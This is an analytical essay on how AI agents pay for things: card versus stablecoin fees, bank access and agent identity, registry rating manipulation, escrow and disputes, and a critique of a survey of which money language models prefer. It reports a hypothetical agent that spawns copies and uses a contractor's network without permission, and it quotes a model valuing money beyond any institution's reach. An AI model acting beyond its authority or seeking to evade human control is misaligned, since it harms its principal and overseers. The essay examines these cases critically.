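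Expected losses (L) may be higher or lower for an agent than for a person. An agent may be better than a tired person at spotting a bad price, but it can also repeat one mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, list model errors, protocol failures, gaps in audit records and the burden of human intervention among the costs that agents add while they reduce others. They don't measure these costs, and say the necessary data aren't yet available globally. Szabo suggested a way to limit losses, using the example of a prepaid phone card, which charges by the minute but can't cost more than its balance. The investor's five-dollar limit caps losses in the same way.

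Supervision (M) is the cost that agent enthusiasts are most likely to underestimate. *The Agent Economy* argues that for payments of a fraction of a cent, human oversight costs far more than the amount transferred, which is true if a person checks every payment. If the investor instead spends ten minutes a month reading the agent's spending log, at $30 an hour, supervision costs $5 a month, or one cent for each of 500 lookups. That is half the price of the data and about ten times the fee on Base. A summary would be quicker to read, but Szabo warned that summaries make room for "salami frauds", overcharges so small and widely spread that nobody notices them. By Williamson's rule, supervision shouldn't affect the choice of rail unless one rail's records are easier to check.

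### Fees at three prices

Stripe's standard US rate for an online card payment is 2.9% plus 30 cents, which Checkout Page checked against Stripe's own pages on November 3 (*Stripe fees in 2026*, 2026). A blockchain charges a fee, known as gas, for the computing work in a transaction, regardless of the amount transferred. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gas for an ordinary x402 payment on Base costs 0.072 cents, which the facilitator pays. Coinbase's facilitator, which has processed more than 100 million transactions, charges sellers nothing for the first 1,000 on-chain transactions each month and 0.1 cents for each one after that.

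Base is built on Ethereum, an older and more expensive blockchain. Figures in *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' payments, imply that a simple token transfer on Ethereum itself costs roughly one to seven cents.

| Purchase | Card at 2.9% + 30 cents | x402 on Base, after the free allowance | Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data figure, 2 cents | 30 cents (15 times the price) | 0.1 cents (5% of the price) | 1 to 7 cents |
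| A $5 purchase | 45 cents (9%) | 0.1 cents | 1 to 7 cents |
| Running shoes, $80 | $2.62 (3.3%) | 0.1 cents | 1 to 7 cents |

Blockchain fees change quickly, so older comparisons can be badly out of date. *A402* (2026), which proposes a competing payment system, estimated in March that 100 x402 requests on Ethereum would cost about $95. At the gas prices that *AgentValve* used in October, the same requests would cost between 60 cents and $3. Both estimates can be correct because they use gas prices that differ by a factor of at least 30.

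Some of the low fees have also been subsidized. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) estimates that the gas for 136.7 million x402 payments, which facilitators covered, would cost about $355,583, or 0.26 cents each, more than twice what Coinbase now charges. When the largest facilitator introduced a fee for each payment in January 2026, x402 volume had its biggest sustained fall. The fall shows that free payments depended on a company's willingness to pay for them, but it isn't good evidence of how ordinary buyers respond to fees, because much of the volume came from operators inflating their own numbers.

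The buyer can face fees too. Coinbase charges 0.5 cents per operation for a hosted wallet after 5,000 free operations a month. Signing a payment and checking it against the owner's spending rules each count as an operation, so an agent past the free limit might pay one cent, ten times the facilitator's fee, to make a two-cent purchase safely. A developer who lets the agent hold its own key avoids this charge but has to build the safeguards.

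The seller pays the 30 cents in the table, not the investor. If the figure costs the investor two cents either way, an agent that only compares prices has no reason to avoid the card, and card rewards might make it slightly cheaper. But the data company would lose 28 cents on every card sale, so it would probably refuse cards for such small amounts, set a minimum purchase or charge card users more. The difference in fees therefore affects agents mostly through what sellers are willing to accept.

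### Paying once for 500 lookups

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from Stripe's rate and similar fees that agents paying cents or less per request "cannot rely on card networks". This is true only if the agent pays by card separately for each request, which the investor's agent doesn't have to do.

If the investor instead pays the data company $10 by card in advance for 500 lookups, the card fee is 59 cents, or about 0.12 cents per lookup. Paying for each lookup through Coinbase's facilitator costs 0.1 cents. Paying in advance therefore reduces the gap between the two methods from about 30 cents per lookup to about 0.02 cents.

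The two methods cost the same for a top-up of about $14, and the card is cheaper for anything larger. The card fee on the $20 that the investor paid last month was about 0.09 cents per lookup. The card's advantage grows when each request costs less. At a tenth of a cent per request, $10 buys 10,000 requests. Paying for them separately on Base would add $10 in facilitator fees, doubling the bill, while the fee on the card top-up would still be 59 cents.

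Blockchain payments can be combined too. Coinbase charges per on-chain transaction, not per request, so with x402's "batch-settlement" scheme, one deposit and one final claim would cover all 500 lookups for 0.2 cents. A card top-up can't be that cheap, because the 2.9% fee applies to top-ups of any size. But the remaining difference is 59 cents on $10 of data, which a seller might accept to reach customers who already have cards.

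The number of sellers makes a much bigger difference. The next table shows the fees on $10 of data, bought as 500 two-cent lookups from either one seller or 500. It assumes the sellers have used up Coinbase's free allowance and that each seller with prepaid accounts requires a $10 top-up.

| Method | One seller | 500 sellers, one lookup each |
|---|---|---|
| A card payment for each lookup | $150.29 | $150.29 |
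| Card top-ups of $10 | $0.59 | $295, with $4,990 left in unused balances |
| An x402 payment for each lookup | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| x402 with batch settlement | $0.002 | $1 or more |

Batching removes most of the fee gap when an agent pays the same seller repeatedly. When it pays hundreds of sellers once each, there is nothing to batch, and separate stablecoin payments are far cheaper than the alternatives. The investor would also need more than 40 hours to open the prepaid accounts, at five minutes each.

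A middleman could change this result. *Bajillion* (O'Grady and Policharla, 2026) describes a system meant for payments as small as a ten-thousandth of a cent, for which even a cheap blockchain costs too much. An agent makes one deposit and can then sign payments to any number of sellers. An operator promises each seller payment and periodically records only the net totals on the blockchain. The operator can't take more than the agent signed for, but it can leave out a payment it promised. The seller can then prove the omission and stop the whole system, though this doesn't recover the missing payment.

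A middleman can combine payments in this way without a blockchain. A company could take $10 from the investor's card and divide it among 500 data sellers, just as Coase's firm replaces many contracts with one. It would first have to sign up all 500 sellers and check that they weren't fraudsters, which is expensive when each earns two cents. Stablecoins therefore have their largest cost advantage where agents buy from many sellers that no middleman has signed up.

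Some of these sellers may not be able to take cards at all. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI’s money bots are here and everyone wants to handle their cash* (April 2026) describes a developer who has no registered company and charges for the use of a data tool. Another developer's agent calls the tool 40,000 times in a week, at a fraction of a cent per call. A card processor has no way to assess the risk of such a business. According to the article, this developer's choice is "stablecoins or nothing", although the developer might also be able to sell through a marketplace that accepts cards.

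### Which purchases suit which rail

Under transaction-cost theory, stablecoins suit small, standard purchases from sellers the agent may never use again. The fixed card fee is too high for these purchases, and a prepaid account isn't worth setting up. The agent also loses little by giving up the right to dispute a charge. Stripe charges the seller $15 for a disputed payment, as much as the data company earns from 750 lookups. O'Grady and Policharla point out that a cheated buyer can keep a list of bad sellers and never return to them.

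According to the theory, a prepaid balance or a session is the better choice for frequent small purchases from one seller, and the underlying payment rail hardly matters. The investor should still keep the balance small, because the seller could raise its prices or go out of business.

A card's protections are worth more on larger purchases of uneven quality, such as the shoes, but they may not be worth their price. The card fee on the shoes is about $2.62 more than the fee on Base. If the card's only benefit were to prevent the complete loss of $80, it would have to do so in more than 3% of purchases to pay for itself. A well-known shop with a good refund policy might cheat or disappoint its customers less often than that. But the shop pays the fee and the investor gets the protection, so the investor has good reason to ask for a card even when a stablecoin would save the two of them money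 overall. How well disputes and contracts protect buyers also depends on what it costs to enforce them.

Erik Reppel of Coinbase, who founded x402, told the Inquirer that he expects consumers to use stablecoins below $5 and credit cards above it. His guess is reasonable, but the cost formula doesn't produce a cutoff at $5 or any other price. At $5, the card's protections would have to be worth about 9% of the price to justify the fee. They might be worth that much with an unknown seller, but almost nothing with a trusted one.

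Machine-readable prices and messages reduce the formula's attention and set-up costs on any payment rail. Permissionless entry reduces set-up costs further and lets in sellers that card processors would reject. Irreversible payments mostly move losses from the seller to the buyer, so an agent acting for the buyer has no cost-based reason to want them unless the seller charges less for them.

The theory doesn't cover several things that would decide the outcome. Companies set card fees and can change them. Mastercard has already promised card-network payments of fractions of a cent, and if it delivers them at a low enough fee, much of the comparison at two cents will no longer apply. It is also unclear how many sellers agents will use. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to search with so little effort that they can consider every available option, which should lead to more one-time purchases.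 But they also expect some sellers to respond by making their prices harder to compare.

Subscriptions may outlast separate payments for each request, whether those are made by card or stablecoin. Agents can handle a different price for every request, but the customers they buy for may still want a predictable bill. Szabo noted that when customers delegate their buying, a flat fee limits how much the agent can cost them. Sellers also have reasons to offer flat fees, since a data company's costs are mostly fixed and another lookup costs it almost nothing. An investor who pays $30 a month for unlimited data makes one card payment a month, and the agent doesn't have to choose how to pay for each lookup.

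## Identity, contracts and disputes: the institutions around a payment

If the investor's $80 shoes never arrive, the card fee will matter much less than who has to refund the money. Besides a way to move money, a buyer needs access to the payment system, an identity the seller can recognize, delivery of what the seller promised, and a remedy if delivery fails. People get these from banks, contract law and courts, and programmers have now built a counterpart to each.

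| What the buyer needs | Institution built for people | Counterpart built for software |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A bank account, which the bank opens after KYC checks | A key pair: a public key that works as an address, and a secret key that signs payments |
| A recognized identity | Legal personality, the status that lets a human or a company own property, make contracts and be sued | An entry in an agent registry, with ratings from earlier customers |
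| Delivery as promised | Contract law | Escrow code that holds the money until the seller meets a condition, and automated checks on the work |
| A remedy | Chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the seller, and courts | Code that returns whatever money is still in escrow |

### Why an agent can't open a bank account

A US bank has to know who its customers are. When the customer is a company, the bank must also "obtain, verify, and record the identities of the beneficial owners", according to guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN (*CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs*, 2026). Beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control the company. The investor's agent is neither a human nor a company, so the only customer the bank can check is the investor.

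The agent can't honestly get around this by starting a company. ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, points out that most, if not all, countries' registration procedures implicitly require a person to take part, either a human or an existing company. The British registration form asks for the name and address of each initial shareholder. An agent might impersonate a human to open an account remotely, but that would be fraud.

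So the agent has to act through the investor's account, and many banks don't want it to. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that four of the biggest US banks turn away agents that use a customer's login. Outside agents can see accounts but can't move money on their own. International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that the banks worry about security, payments the customer never authorized, and who would be liable for them.

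Liability is still unsettled. *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, an opinion piece in American Banker, suggests that liability could shift to the company that provides the agent. Regulators are looking into whether banks' liability policies for agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

Other institutions are giving agents conditional access. Ant International, a payments company, launched a business account in September that agents can use within set permissions. The account still belongs to a business, so the headline of PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) slightly overstates the change. Singapore's central bank wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent moves money, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission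 Slip* (2026). Such checks are often called "know your agent" (KYA), after "know your customer" (KYC).

Restrictions like these make it harder to tell what agents prefer. If the investor's bank blocks the agent and the agent pays in USDC instead, the payment looks the same on the public ledger as one from an agent that prefers stablecoins. *A402* calls blockchains a natural foundation for agents' payments, partly because banks require a legal identity that an agent may lack. But the investor has a legal identity, as does nearly anyone who would fund an agent's wallet. The agent lacks the bank's permission, which the bank could soon decide to grant.

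Banks could still push many payments onto blockchains by excluding AI agents. Those payments might return if banks later accepted agents, whereas payments that moved because stablecoins were cheaper or faster probably wouldn't. *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (International Business Times, 2026) describes stablecoin and crypto firms competing with banks for deposits, which gives banks a commercial reason to accept agents.

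Stablecoin issuers will have to check identities too, but probably not those of agents. In *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, Sanneh (2026) reported that US regulators want issuers to check only the customers they serve directly, and that they provisionally rejected a wider duty as unfeasible. Under the proposed rule, the investor could buy USDC on an exchange and send five dollars to the agent's wallet, and the issuer would not have to check who holds the wallet.

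### Which agent did it?

A seller can use a key pair to check that today's payment and last week's were signed with the same key, but not to find out who signed them, which matters when something goes wrong.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a person in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up a slow home internet connection. The person accepts, and the assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the change. Something similar could happen to the investor if the investor's agent hired five others to collect data and one of them bought stolen records.

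Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an agent's action to a human principal, much as know-your-customer checks connect an account to a customer. "Thick" identity separates agents from one another, so that the law can penalize the agent that misbehaved.

Thin identity lets a victim sue the investor, but that wouldn't prevent much harm if the investor set up the agent carefully and still couldn't foresee what it would do. The paper compares this to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The law punishes the employee and not only the company, because Walmart often had no way to know what the employee was planning.

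Punishing an agent only works if the punishment reaches the right agent, and the paper gives six reasons why this is hard. Agents work in swarms and mix models from different companies. Their parts change over time, some exist for only seconds, and anyone can copy them halfway through a job. Nobody can reliably tell from outside what their goals are.

The proposed solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would be on public record. Each A-corp would have a secret key. The agent holding the key could give other agents limited tokens, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. A seller would check the token and wouldn't need to know which copy of the AI was using it. Anything an agent did with a valid token would count as the company's own act, so the company couldn't escape a debt by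 arguing that a subagent had exceeded its authority. This rule would help sellers, but a company whose key was stolen might have to pay for the thief's purchases.

According to the paper, the A-corp should also produce thick identity. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. The agents in charge would therefore have good reason to share control only with agents that want the same things, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like one agent with stable goals, and the threat of a fine should influence it.

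The thin half of this proposal is convincing because it is mostly ordinary company law with digital signatures added. The thick half is a prediction about how AIs would behave in a market that doesn't exist yet. Arbel and his co-authors built a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but that is a much easier test than a real market. An A-corp with five dollars also has very little to lose, and the paper favors limited liability, which normally protects the owners' other assets. As the paper notes, courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, but then the punishment falls on humans again.

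Argentina may try something similar. In May, its government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the same three scholars. Such a company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name and pay for harm its agents cause. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to our financial, economic and political systems. The three scholars think registration and revocable credentials would answer his objection. But the bill provides for neither, so a victim might never find out which company's agent did the damage.

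Another scholar, Shruti Rajagopalan, doubts that personhood is the right place to start. In a paper quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Governing agentic AI*, 2026), she calls it neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has recognized nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute or replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human can be held responsible. If she is right, an A-corp's assets may be a poor substitute for a person in charge.

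### A registry that anyone can join

An agent can look up an unfamiliar data seller in a public registry. ERC-8004, a standard for such registries, went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and where to reach its services. Its Reputation Registry stores customers' ratings, each with a number and optional labels such as "uptime". A Validation Registry would store independent checks of an agent's work, but it wasn't yet running on the main networks in mid-May. Anyone can register without approval, and an owner can sell an identity token, apparently with its ratings attached.

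For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation record on three blockchains up to May 13, along with the files they linked to, the fees, and related x402 payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
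| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers that look coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those reviewers are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of leaving a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents list a service. The rest may be honest, since people can reserve an identity before they have anything to offer, but the number of registrations is a very poor measure of how many agents are in business.

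The ratings have worse problems. Reviewers can submit almost any number on any scale, so the registry mixes scores out of 5, scores out of 100 and, in hundreds of cases on Base, an agent's revenue. The registry's own summary function takes a plain average of these numbers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this but little other manipulation, because the median agent needs only one more perfect score to reach an average of 90.

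To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced which account had first sent each reviewer the coins to pay fees, and grouped reviewers with the same original funder. Strangers can share a funder, for example if they withdrew coins from the same exchange, so the percentages may include some innocent reviewers. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, leaving the same scores and labels. A separate check on Base supports the same conclusion without relying on funders. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent USDC by the type of transfer that x402 uses, so the others can't have been rating something they bought with USDC through x402.

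The suspicious ratings sometimes lowered an agent's score. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them typically raised the score by 9 points for agents that also had other ratings. Many of the suspicious ratings may come from programs that rate agents in bulk, without trying to promote any particular agent.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating include proof of a real transaction, such as an x402 payment. That would help, but a seller could pay its own agent from a second wallet and get the money back, less a fee of perhaps a tenth of a cent. They also want to limit the influence of each person instead of each address. This is a better defense, but somebody has to work out which addresses belong to the same person, and a permissionless registry was meant to avoid that kind of check. ERC-8004's designers warned that unfiltered averages are easy to manipulate, and they left the scoring to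 outside services they expected to appear later. The study covers only the registry's first three and a half months, and such services may improve.

### Paying before delivery

A seller with a good record can still fail to deliver. An x402 seller runs some risk of working for nothing, but *A402* points out that the buyer is also at risk, because the money moves before the seller releases the result. The facilitator doesn't check that the seller did the work, so the buyer may pay two cents to a seller that withholds the figure. Buyers who pay over Lightning through L402 face the same risk, since the agent's receipt proves that it paid but not that the seller delivered.

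*A402* tries to make payment and delivery happen together or not at all. It relies on trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and which can prove to outsiders what program it is running. The agent's side first locks up a deposit on the blockchain. After that, each purchase works roughly as follows:

1. A manager program called the vault, which runs in trusted hardware, sends the seller the agent's request with an incomplete signature for the payment.
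2. The seller's program carries out the request in its own trusted hardware.
3. The seller completes the signature with a secret, which the hardware ties to running the program and delivering the result.
4. Anyone who has the incomplete signature can work out the secret from the completed one, so the seller can't collect the money and keep the secret to itself.

The blockchain records only the deposit and the final balance. If the vault disappears, both sides can still recover their money on the blockchain. The prototype handled up to 2,875 requests per second, with a delay of about a third of a second.

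This is a real improvement for buying computation, but the guarantee is limited. Everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the design doesn't cover attacks that extract secrets by observing a processor from outside. "Correctly executed" also means only that the right program ran. If the data company's database contains last year's Bitcoin figure, the hardware will still confirm that the right program returned it. The guarantee also doesn't extend to the delivery of physical goods, such as running shoes.

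*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) borrows the card networks' method of reserving money first and collecting it later for purchases like the shoes. Coinbase and Shopify had already written escrow code for this in 2025. The new protocol, from the company XDC AI, adds rules for coordinating the escrow with a shop's own order system. The shop signs an offer that fixes the price, deadlines and refund rules. The agent's $80 goes into escrow, and once the shop's system reports that the order has shipped, an operator triggers the payment to the shop. If that doesn't happen in time, the investor can take the money back without anyone's permission.

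The protocol gives the shop a shipping deadline earlier than the escrow's expiry. If the escrow expired at 6:00 and the shop shipped at 5:59, the investor could reclaim the $80 before the shop's claim reached the blockchain, and keep the shoes. The gap has to cover the time the operator takes to submit the claim, the time the blockchain takes to include it and make it final, and any difference between the shop's clock and the escrow's. If these add up to five minutes, the shop has until 5:55, and the escrow rejects any claim with a later shipping time.

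The protocol also requires each offer to specify whose confirmation releases the money and how long the buyer has to challenge it, with an optional arbiter. This is useful because most agent-payment designs specify only that payment happens "on fulfilment". But Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that the signed receipt shows only what the seller's system reported and doesn't prove that the seller sent anything. If the operator releases the money too early, the investor has to rely on the challenge or on a refund, which the seller's system calculates under the seller's rules. A chargeback would protect the investor better, because the cardholder's bank can take the money back even if the shop objects. The protocol's makers haven't yet measured how a working version performs.

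Escrow therefore helps most when a seller disappears, and much less when the seller ships the wrong shoes.

### Who decides whether the work was good

The wrong shoes might also be the agent's fault, if it ordered a size 9 for an investor who wears a 10. In that case, the mandate was valid, the payment went through and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) separates six questions in such a dispute: whether the agent had permission, what it did, whether that satisfied its instructions, who caused any failure, what the failure cost, and who should now pay. Payment protocols and mandates deal mainly with permission and moving the money.

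*RAILS* proposes answers to all six. The parties sign a description of the job and agree on what will count as evidence. Several kinds of checker, including simple programs, language models and human arbiters, then examine the result, and their combined verdict determines who gets the money. No significant payment may rest on evidence below the agreed standard. That rule excludes weak evidence, such as an agent's own report that it did well, but a checker can still reach the wrong verdict from good evidence.

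De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan argue against letting a language model decide everything, even though it would be cheaper. Their reasons are that AI judges tend to favor longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers like their own, and that a party to the dispute can write text designed to sway them. These faults are much less tolerable when the verdict decides who keeps $40,000 than in a benchmark.

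A program can check some deliveries automatically. It can run tests on software that an agent bought, or buy the same Bitcoin figure from a second company for another two cents and compare the two. But it can't try on the shoes, and if the investor pays a designer for a "professional-looking" logo, somebody has to decide what that phrase means.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that whether this work stays with people and organizations depends on how much it costs to verify a result and how easily one party can transfer responsibility for it to another. When verification is cheap and responsibility is easy to transfer, agents can buy the service as a component from anyone. Otherwise, as with an audit that somebody has to sign, one organization keeps control of the evidence, the review and the signature, even if software does most of the work. They illustrate this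 theory with examples but don't test it on data. Still, it fits the investor's purchases well. The agent can buy figures anywhere, but if the finished report goes to clients, a named person will have to take responsibility for it.

### Institutions with no human model

Agents may not need a copy of every human institution. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) argues that familiar institutions such as auctions and service contracts are a small sample of the possible ones, suited to humans in particular. A plumber's skill, duty to do the job and right to be paid all belong to one person because nobody can copy a plumber. With software, each can belong to a different party. The paper therefore treats institutions as a space to search, describing each one by features such as who takes part, who owes what to whom, who knows what, and which obligations last.

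A small simulation shows that the rules can change the number of economic participants even when the technical activity stays the same. Sixteen software providers and sixteen exact copies of their route-planning skill handled 64 paid tasks under three sets of rules. Under the first, each copy was a new supplier that owned its skill, was obliged to do the work and got paid. Under the second, the original owner licensed the skill and collected the payment, while a temporary program with no account did each task and then disappeared. Under the third, each copy was a successor that shared its original's duties but didn't inherit its money. The technical record showed the same tasks, routes and completion times under all three, but there were 40 economic participants under the first and third sets of rules and only 24 under the second.

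Under the licensing rules, a buyer with a complaint couldn't collect anything unless the owner were also liable, because the program that owes the work has no money and no longer exists. The simulation didn't test how well any of the rules would handle such a complaint, because every task succeeded. It shows only that people can write such institutions down and run them, which is a first step. Gurney and Morstatter also allow that the search may keep leading back to familiar human institutions, which would suggest that those institutions work for reasons largely unrelated to human limits. The A-corp is already a step toward them, since it puts any number of copies inside one stable legal entity.

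### What still has no substitute

Institutions built for machines are nearly adequate for small, standard purchases. An agent can join the network with a key pair, and if a seller cheats it out of two cents, it can buy elsewhere. But only a legislature, not a programmer, can give an A-corp the legal personality it needs to own property or appear in court.

Courts are the hardest to replace, mainly because escrow can pay out only what somebody put in. If a wrong figure leads the investor to lose $10,000 on a trade, a refund returns only two cents. A court can order the seller to pay far more than the price, from property the seller never set aside. The investor might not win, since data companies often limit their liability in their terms, but can at least bring a claim. Code could imitate this by making sellers deposit large sums in advance, but a company that earns two cents a sale can't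 lock up $10,000 for every customer. Courts can also hear claims from people who never agreed to any protocol, such as the owner of stolen records that an agent bought.

Going to court is slow and expensive, and for an $80 pair of shoes the investor would much rather dispute a card payment. A lawsuit also requires a person or company to sue, and a cryptographic key doesn't identify one, even if its ratings are perfect. Before an agent makes a large purchase from a stranger, it should find out the seller's legal name and address, whichever payment system it uses.

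## What language models say when asked which money they would use

Fees and refund rights give the investor reasons to choose one payment method over another, but the language model running the investor's agent may favor some kinds of money before anyone mentions a price. In March 2026, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* reported how 36 models answered questions about saving, pricing, paying and settling debts. Bitcoin was the most common answer overall, and stablecoins were the most common for payments.

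The institute, an American nonprofit that advocates for Bitcoin, concluded that "AI Agents Will Demand Bitcoin Infrastructure". Its interest in the result is a good reason to check the study's design, which is fairly easy because the institute published its prompt, its rules for sorting answers and the totals for every model.

### How the institute asked

Each model received the same system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts), which described it as an autonomous agent working independently in a digital economy. It then received a scenario, such as having 100,000 "units of value" to store for five years, and had to say what it would use and why. There were 28 scenarios, seven for each of four uses of money, and none listed options to choose from.

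The Bitcoin Policy Institute ran each scenario nine times per model, combining three temperatures (settings for how random the output is) with three seeds (numbers that fix the random choices). This produced 9,072 answers across 36 models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then sorted each answer into one of seven categories. The "fiat" category, meaning government-issued money, included bank transfers and traditional payment processors, so a choice to pay by card would count as fiat. If an answer divided the money among several instruments, the largest share decided the category.

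| Use of money | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Fiat and bank money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Setting prices | 47.0% | 29.5% | 15.7% |
| Everyday payments | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% |
| Settlement | 30.9% | 43.4% | 8.8% |
| All answers | 48.3% | 33.2% | 8.9% |

Bitcoin leads overall only because of the savings questions. Without them, stablecoins lead Bitcoin 42% to 38%. This matters for agents that buy things, since a wallet holding five dollars for data lookups isn't used for saving.

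The figure of 9,072 responses makes the survey look larger than it is, because there are only 28 questions, each accounting for 3.6% of the total. The institute describes output at a temperature of zero as fully deterministic, in which case changing the seed produces the same answer three times. Six of the models didn't support setting either the temperature or the seed. Bitcoin's share barely moved between temperatures, from 48.1% to 48.7%, and the institute takes this as confirmation that the preferences are "embedded in model weights". The comparison does make random variation an unlikely explanation, but it didn't test the effect of the wording, which never changed.

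### Criteria that suit Bitcoin

The system prompt instructs the models to decide purely on the properties of each kind of money. It lists the ones that matter, including ordinary properties such as speed, cost, reliability, volatility and how well the money keeps its value over the years, as well as programmability, censorship resistance (nobody can easily block a payment) and counterparty risk (whoever holds or owes the money might not hand it over).

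Bitcoin's supporters have recommended it for years as hard to block and free of counterparty risk. Byron Gilliam, who wrote Blockworks' *Will AIs choose bitcoin?*, thinks the researchers "may have led the witness a little". The internet is full of articles about crypto's censorship resistance, so it wouldn't be surprising if a model trained on them gave the same advice. The list includes volatility, which counts against Bitcoin, but it doesn't mention refunds, legal duties or whether the seller accepts the money.

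The prompt also doesn't mention anyone the agent works for. The investor's agent should care that the investor can dispute a charge, because it is spending the investor's money. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave its lack of legal personhood as a reason to avoid banks. That makes sense for an agent that manages its own money and works for nobody, but much less for one with an investor's card.

In some answers, models treated being beyond the reach of banks and other institutions as an advantage in itself. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of bitcoin in self-custody, "No bank can freeze my account, no institution can deny me access". The prompt had named censorship resistance as something to look for, so this answer is weak evidence that the model wants to escape human control. The same answer would be more worrying from an agent that knew it was spending someone else's money.

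Three of the seven savings questions come close to describing Bitcoin. One describes savings that depend as little as possible on any single third party, institution or platform. Another describes a store of value that will last 10 to 20 years without relying on one institution, and the third describes one that isn't tied to any single country's monetary policy or banking system. Dollars in a bank meet none of these requirements. But these questions can't account for the whole result. Even if every model had always answered "Bitcoin" to these three, Bitcoin would still have been 63% of the answers to the other four.

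The institute also emphasizes 86 answers in which models proposed pricing things in units of energy or computing, such as kilowatt-hours. It says that no prompt suggested this, but the system prompt tells each model that it manages its own computational resources, which is at least a hint.

### Where the 48% and the 91% come from

According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, Anthropic's models, which made up 12 of the 36, chose Bitcoin 68% of the time on average. DeepSeek's four models averaged 52%. Google, xAI, MiniMax and OpenAI had five models each, which averaged 43%, 39%, 35% and 26% respectively. Counting each lab equally lowers Bitcoin's overall share from 48.3% to about 43.8%.

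Equal weighting isn't obviously right either, because an estimate of what agents in general would choose should probably give more weight to the models that more agents use. The labs differ so much that almost any total depends on which labs' models are in the sample. Bitcoin was the most common choice for 11 of Anthropic's 12 models. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which often broke character or refused to answer. Haiku 4.5 was also used to classify all the models' answers. Among the other labs' models, Bitcoin was the most common choice for 11 and stablecoins for 13.

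A model's most common choice may be only slightly ahead of the others. MiniMax M1 is one of the 22 models that the institute counts for Bitcoin, but it chose Bitcoin in 30% of its answers and stablecoins and fiat in 28% each. *Mind the Gap* criticizes forced choices between two options because they merge strong preference, indifference and uncertainty into one result. The institute asked open-ended questions, but its results have a similar problem because its sorting rules reduced even a mixed answer to one category.

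The institute's other headline finding is that 91% of answers favored "digitally-native money over fiat". That figure counts stablecoins as an alternative to fiat, although the common ones are promises to pay dollars. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Love to Hold Bitcoin and Spend Stablecoins, Study Finds* points out that the data look very different if stablecoins count as an extension of traditional finance. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, stablecoins and fiat together made up 76.6% of answers. Across all the models, counting stablecoins with fiat lowers the 91% to 56%.

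Whether to group stablecoins with bitcoin or with bank deposits depends on the question. Software can hold either USDC or bitcoin with a key and doesn't need its own bank account. But Circle can freeze USDC, and nobody can freeze bitcoin in the same way. If the worry is that agents will prefer money nobody can stop, stablecoins belong closer to bank deposits, and the 91% figure greatly overstates the evidence for that preference.

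### Do abler models favor Bitcoin?

The institute also reports that "Smarter Models Prefer Bitcoin More". Its main evidence comes from four Anthropic models. Claude 3 Haiku chose Bitcoin in 41.3% of answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 82.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 89.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 91.3%.

The series leaves out eight Anthropic models, including the two newest in the survey. Claude Opus 4.6 chose Bitcoin in 76.6% of answers, well below Opus 4.5. The drop was larger for Sonnet, from 88.5% with Sonnet 4.5 to 52.0% with Sonnet 4.6, while fiat rose from zero to 27%.

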